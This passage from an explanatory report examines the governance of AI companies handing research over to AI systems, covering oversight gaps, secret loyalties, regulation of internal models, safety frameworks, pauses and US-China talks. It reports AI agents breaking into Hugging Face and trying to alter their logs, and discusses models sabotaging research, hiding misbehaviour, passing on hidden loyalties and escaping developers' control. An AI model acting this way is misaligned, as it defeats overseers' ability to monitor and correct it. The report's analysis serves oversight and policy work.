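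Greenblatt's argument is logically sound but easy to abuse. If a company thinks deference has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and a rival's success has a 30% chance, deferring first looks responsible. The rival may make the same calculation about the company. Each would then take a risk it would consider unacceptable if the other didn't exist, and each has an interest in believing that the other is more dangerous.

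AI companies have alternatives to handing over control. A company could stop making its models more capable, let others overtake it, and give them its safety research. According to the roadmap, people might later see this as the obviously moral choice, but chief executives would probably reject it. AI systems under human control could also help to create computer emulations of human brains, which would work at the speed of software without raising the same doubts about their values. One roadmap author guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years and possibly trillions of dollars. Developers could also try to build AI watchdogs so good that people could let AI systems make decisions without having to trust them, though Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine a version that would work. A company with a lead of a few months has too little time for most of these options,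 so refusing to hand over is realistic mainly if its competitors slow down as well.

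## Why the handover is a problem for governance, and what can be done

A company that refuses to hand over its research to AI may lose to one that does, and only governments can make every company slow down at once. But governments can't see how far the handover has gone, because companies use their best research systems internally before they release anything. Passing a law can also take years, which would be far too long in an intelligence explosion.

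Chan, Winter and colleagues see three dangers in such an acceleration. AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of AI systems, and whoever controls the systems could escape the usual checks on power.

### Too little time to adapt

In some fields, rapid progress would be more dangerous because threats would speed up more than defences. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Suppose that designing either takes a year and a vaccination campaign takes another year. If AI cuts the design time to a month, attackers could release a dozen new viruses in the time it takes to vaccinate people against one.

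Computer security may be different, since attackers and defenders both work mostly with software and could both speed up, but organisations would still have to approve and install fixes. The order in which abilities arrive also matters. For example, a model that is very good at biology is more dangerous if it arrives before reliable safeguards against misuse.

Political leaders would also have less time to make decisions. In a paper for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

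The danger comes from speeding up technology while people still think, argue and vote at the old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everybody is awake for only 100 minutes a day. If human thought sped up as well, the same events would just happen faster.

### Losing the ability to oversee research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can increase the need for oversight, because AI systems produce more code and experiments to check, and each decision matters more if the next model is a larger step than the last. It can also reduce the oversight that research gets, because companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may understand less of the work.

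Suppose a company's safeguards catch 95% of its agents' attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour. If the agents make 20 attempts a year, about one gets through. If the company then runs 100 times as many agents and they behave no better, about 100 get through. To keep the number at one, the safeguards would have to catch 99.95%.

The logs that AI systems leave can help narrow the gap, especially if other AI systems search them for problems. But they help only if the systems being logged can't change them, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to change theirs.

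Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their developer's computers and form networks that nobody could easily shut down. The worst outcome they consider is human extinction.

### Weaker checks on power

Courts, parliaments, competitors and rival states can restrain one another as long as none can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. An intelligence explosion could end that balance. A country with a modest lead in military research, for example in cyberwarfare, might turn it into a decisive one within months. Its rivals could see this coming and attack first.

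Something similar could happen within a country. Seizing power normally requires the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, far fewer people would have to agree. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses this danger from AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with a secret loyalty built into them, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful models.

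Handing AI development over to AI systems would make secret loyalties more dangerous. Someone who gave one model a secret loyalty might not have to tamper with the next, because the first model could pass the loyalty on while helping to train its successor. Automated research would also leave fewer human researchers who might notice.

Better alignment doesn't prevent an owner from using AI to stage a coup, because a system that faithfully pursues its owner's goals is useful for that too.

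### Preparations that have to come first

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against concentrating on alignment and leaving everything else to an aligned superintelligence. They say some of the dangers will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions will work only if people adopt them before the intelligence explosion.

As long as nobody knows which country or company will end up ahead, each has a reason to sign an agreement to share power, because the agreement protects it if it loses. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from signing.

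MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to spread data centres and chip production across several democracies, and to keep frontier AI available to many users. They also propose building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making, removing rules that needlessly prevent governments from using AI, and starting early on laws for new areas such as the rights of digital minds. Spreading out computing power makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also increases the number of parties that would have to agree to slow down.

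Chan, Winter and colleagues add emergency plans for sudden job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI. They also suggest requiring governments' AI systems to obey the law, even when an official orders them to break it. Citizens' groups would need good AI systems of their own to detect and challenge abuses. Most of these measures would be useful even if progress never accelerated, which makes them easier to justify than measures that slow AI down.

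### Why the transition might be milder

An intelligence explosion could also bring AI's benefits, such as medical cures, years or decades sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues give several reasons why the dangers might be smaller than they fear. AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they are superhuman in general. Even a superintelligence might have to wait for experiments, new supply chains and official permits. And AI could speed up safety research as well as the research that makes systems more capable.

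The need for physical work is a good reason to doubt that everything would change within months. It would delay new weapons that require factories, but it would delay vaccines too, and it would do little to slow cyberattacks or political manipulation.

Rivals might also keep one another in check if they catch up quickly enough, but the same lag leaves them further behind when progress is faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. At ten times today's pace, the leader would gain more in four months than it now does in three years.

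### Measuring automation inside companies

Governments can't respond to an acceleration they don't know about. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators that companies could track. The table shows seven of them.

| Indicator | How a company would measure it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage tests | Tell an AI system to sabotage research in a realistic test environment, and count how often the safeguards catch it | If they catch less, the safeguards are falling behind |
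| Defects | Find the share of AI-written code and analyses that turn out to be faulty, at each level of human checking | If it rises, the checks are too weak |
| Subversion incidents | Count real attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | If they rise, research needs more oversight |
| Permissions | List what AI systems may do without human approval | If the list grows, decisions are passing to AI |
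| Use of compute | Record how much goes to each research activity | If more goes to running AI internally, AI may be doing more of the research |
| Capital share | Divide spending on compute by total research spending | If it rises, machines may be replacing researchers |
| Staff | Count researchers by seniority | If numbers fall, fewer people can oversee the work |

None of these indicators is reliable alone. The capital share also rises when a company pays for a larger training run. Sabotage tests measure how well the safeguards work against a system instructed to misbehave, but not how often a system would misbehave without such instructions. It would be much more worrying if several indicators moved together, for instance if AI systems took part in more high-stakes decisions while the defects in their work increased.

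Companies could also compare how much AI helps safety teams and other teams, which would show whether safety research was falling behind.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide averages. But averages could hide a single company that had automated far more than the rest.

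Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider making standardised reports compulsory. They also suggest independent tests before a company uses a new system internally, or auditors who work inside the company. The United States already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Auditors inside an AI company could read the research records instead of relying on a summary, but they would need considerable expertise, and most people who have it work for the companies.

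### Laws on internal use

Most laws on frontier AI focus on when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws and bills from 2025 treat models that a company uses only internally. These models often have fewer safeguards than the public versions, and can have access to the company's code and permission to start training runs.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to explain how they assess the risk of a catastrophe from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers also have to review these assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could run thousands of automated researchers and claim that it was still testing them.

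The European Union's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems built only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not apply to a company that uses AI to develop commercial models. A code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
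| What regulators learn about purely internal models | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Mainly the company's general safety framework |
| Who decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report | The company | The company | The company |
| When the company must report a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | At any stage of the model's life |

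Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. New York also requires large developers to register, so regulators know which companies to watch. California protects employees who report dangers. Neither state has an independent way to check whether a company's summaries are accurate.

Letting companies decide what counts as a major change is a serious weakness, because an internal model can change a little every day. Suppose a company assesses a model in January. In February it trains the model on the company's own code, gives it new tools and connects it to other agents. By March the model may be far more capable, though no single change seemed large enough to report.

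Regulators may also have to know about a system before they can ask about it. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the US government demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying systems that don't comply applies only when the developer releases them outside the company. A company that never released its automated researcher could avoid the ban, even if that system built everything the company sold.

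Lawmakers could fix part of this by defining extensive use, for example as a certain number of agents or share of research compute. But using a model for research and testing it can be the same activity. Kwon and Casper point out that a poor definition could burden ordinary research.

### What developers have promised

The largest developers have also written rules for themselves. A company tests each model, and if the model reaches a certain level of ability, the company must strengthen its safeguards before going further.

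OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger security for a model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement, as GPT-6.2 Astra has. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one threshold for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress. A higher one covers models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. As a model reaches these thresholds, the company is supposed to protect the model's weights better against theft and review the model's safety before large-scale internal use.

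Anthropic's 2025 policy set its lower threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company no longer promised to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

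Such thresholds can affect what a company does. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant that it needed stronger safeguards. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then released Astra with restrictions. This kind of threshold is more like a checkpoint than a permanent limit, and a company might treat an automated researcher the same way.

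Companies can also change their rules when a model gets close to a threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework after Astra neared the Critical level. A revision can make rules stricter, and OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use. But nobody outside the company can prevent a revision that weakens them.

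A competitor without such monitoring can do 20% more work with the same chips. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a company's compute grows by 20% in less than two months at the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use for spending and chip prices.

### Pauses and speed limits

Companies have shown that they can stop work when they choose to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The Greek technology news site InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI later also suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed the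 pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

Each company decided for itself when to pause and resume. OpenAI complained that it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. That disadvantage would grow in an intelligence explosion. If research were ten times as fast as today, a company that paused for six weeks would give up more than a year of progress at today's pace.

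Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development across the industry and for independent evaluators inside AI companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported him, but the companies had not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation. Amodei has since proposed legislation on the pace of development.

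President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company that found it too expensive could ignore it without breaking the law. Outside auditors could still be useful if they published enough for customers and lawmakers to notice.

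Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They think society should decide how far AI may go, but leave open who would enforce the limits.

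Any such limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI wants to base it partly on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity.

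Developers can calculate perplexity during training with little extra computation, but it is hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one quarter. If one model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity on the word is 2. If the other treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from letting a model reason for longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges both problems. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at research.

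OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and wants the requirements for crossing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. That seems a better basis for a limit, because it concerns control directly. It also fits an OpenAI post, quoted by Business Today, which says that whether to go ahead with fully autonomous self-improvement should depend on the ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices.

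### Power to impose a pause

Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider capping how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Governments could also prepare to stop particular research workloads in data centres, or require companies to run automated researchers on networks with no outside connection. A stop order could be narrow, requiring a data centre to shut down a company's automated research while it continued to serve hospitals and other customers.

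A government could abuse the power to pause AI development by slowing down every company except its favourite. If it controlled that company, this would create the concentration of power that the pause was meant to prevent. Clear criteria and a right of appeal to a court would make such abuse harder. But if AI systems made years' worth of progress in the three months a court took to decide, the ruling would come too late, so governments would probably have to order the pause first and justify it afterwards.

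Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI would improve medicine. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, delaying it by a year would lead to six million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the probability of AI killing all eight billion people alive by more than 0.075 percentage points.

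This makes a year's delay look worthwhile to anyone who thinks it would reduce the risk even slightly. It is hard to know whether it would. A delay might help a great deal if researchers used the year to improve their safeguards, but it could make things worse if careful companies stopped and careless ones caught up.

### The United States and China

National rules don't apply to foreign competitors. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anyone proposing an American pause would have to answer that argument.

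OpenAI proposes international technical standards as a remedy, including common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on when a loss of human oversight should lead to an immediate review. Each government would decide whether to make the standards law. OpenAI does not intend them as a system of licences or compulsory testing before release, so they would make companies easier to compare but would not stop any of them.

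In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue but uses that term for AI in general. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

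The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese computers, China might mistake it for an attack by the US government. According to Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting, which still has many gaps.

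Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both countries keep to the agreement, it would not limit the use of AI to build better AI.

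It is unclear how much further the two governments would go. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. But at the summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". A few days earlier, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the talks as friendly but without a major breakthrough. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

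### Verification and deterrence

If the two countries agreed to limit automated research, each would want proof that the other was complying. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to provide it, which use security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people such as whistleblowers. Much of the technology still has to be built or tested.

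A software intelligence explosion would be especially hard to verify because it needs no new chips. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but the same machines could serve customers one day and run automated researchers the next. Inspectors would need to find out what kind of work the chips were doing without learning the other country's secrets.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), proposes deterrence instead. A country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every country believed the threat, none would have much reason to start such a project.

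Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to see. An intelligence explosion inside existing data centres might show few outward signs, so a rival could notice it too late, or could mistake ordinary progress for an intelligence explosion, which could start a war. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore suggest that countries make clear in advance whether and how they would respond to a rapid expansion of automated research, and practise their responses in war games.

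Wang, who now heads AI at Meta, wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, deterrence solves only part of the problem, because it is meant to stop any one country from getting ahead, and all of them could still lose control.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a US-Chinese agreement, aimed at both problems, to delay superintelligence. The agreement would have to cover algorithm research as well as chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 after five years and two after ten. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would sooner or later miss a forbidden project, but watching every small group of chips would require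 far more intrusive powers.
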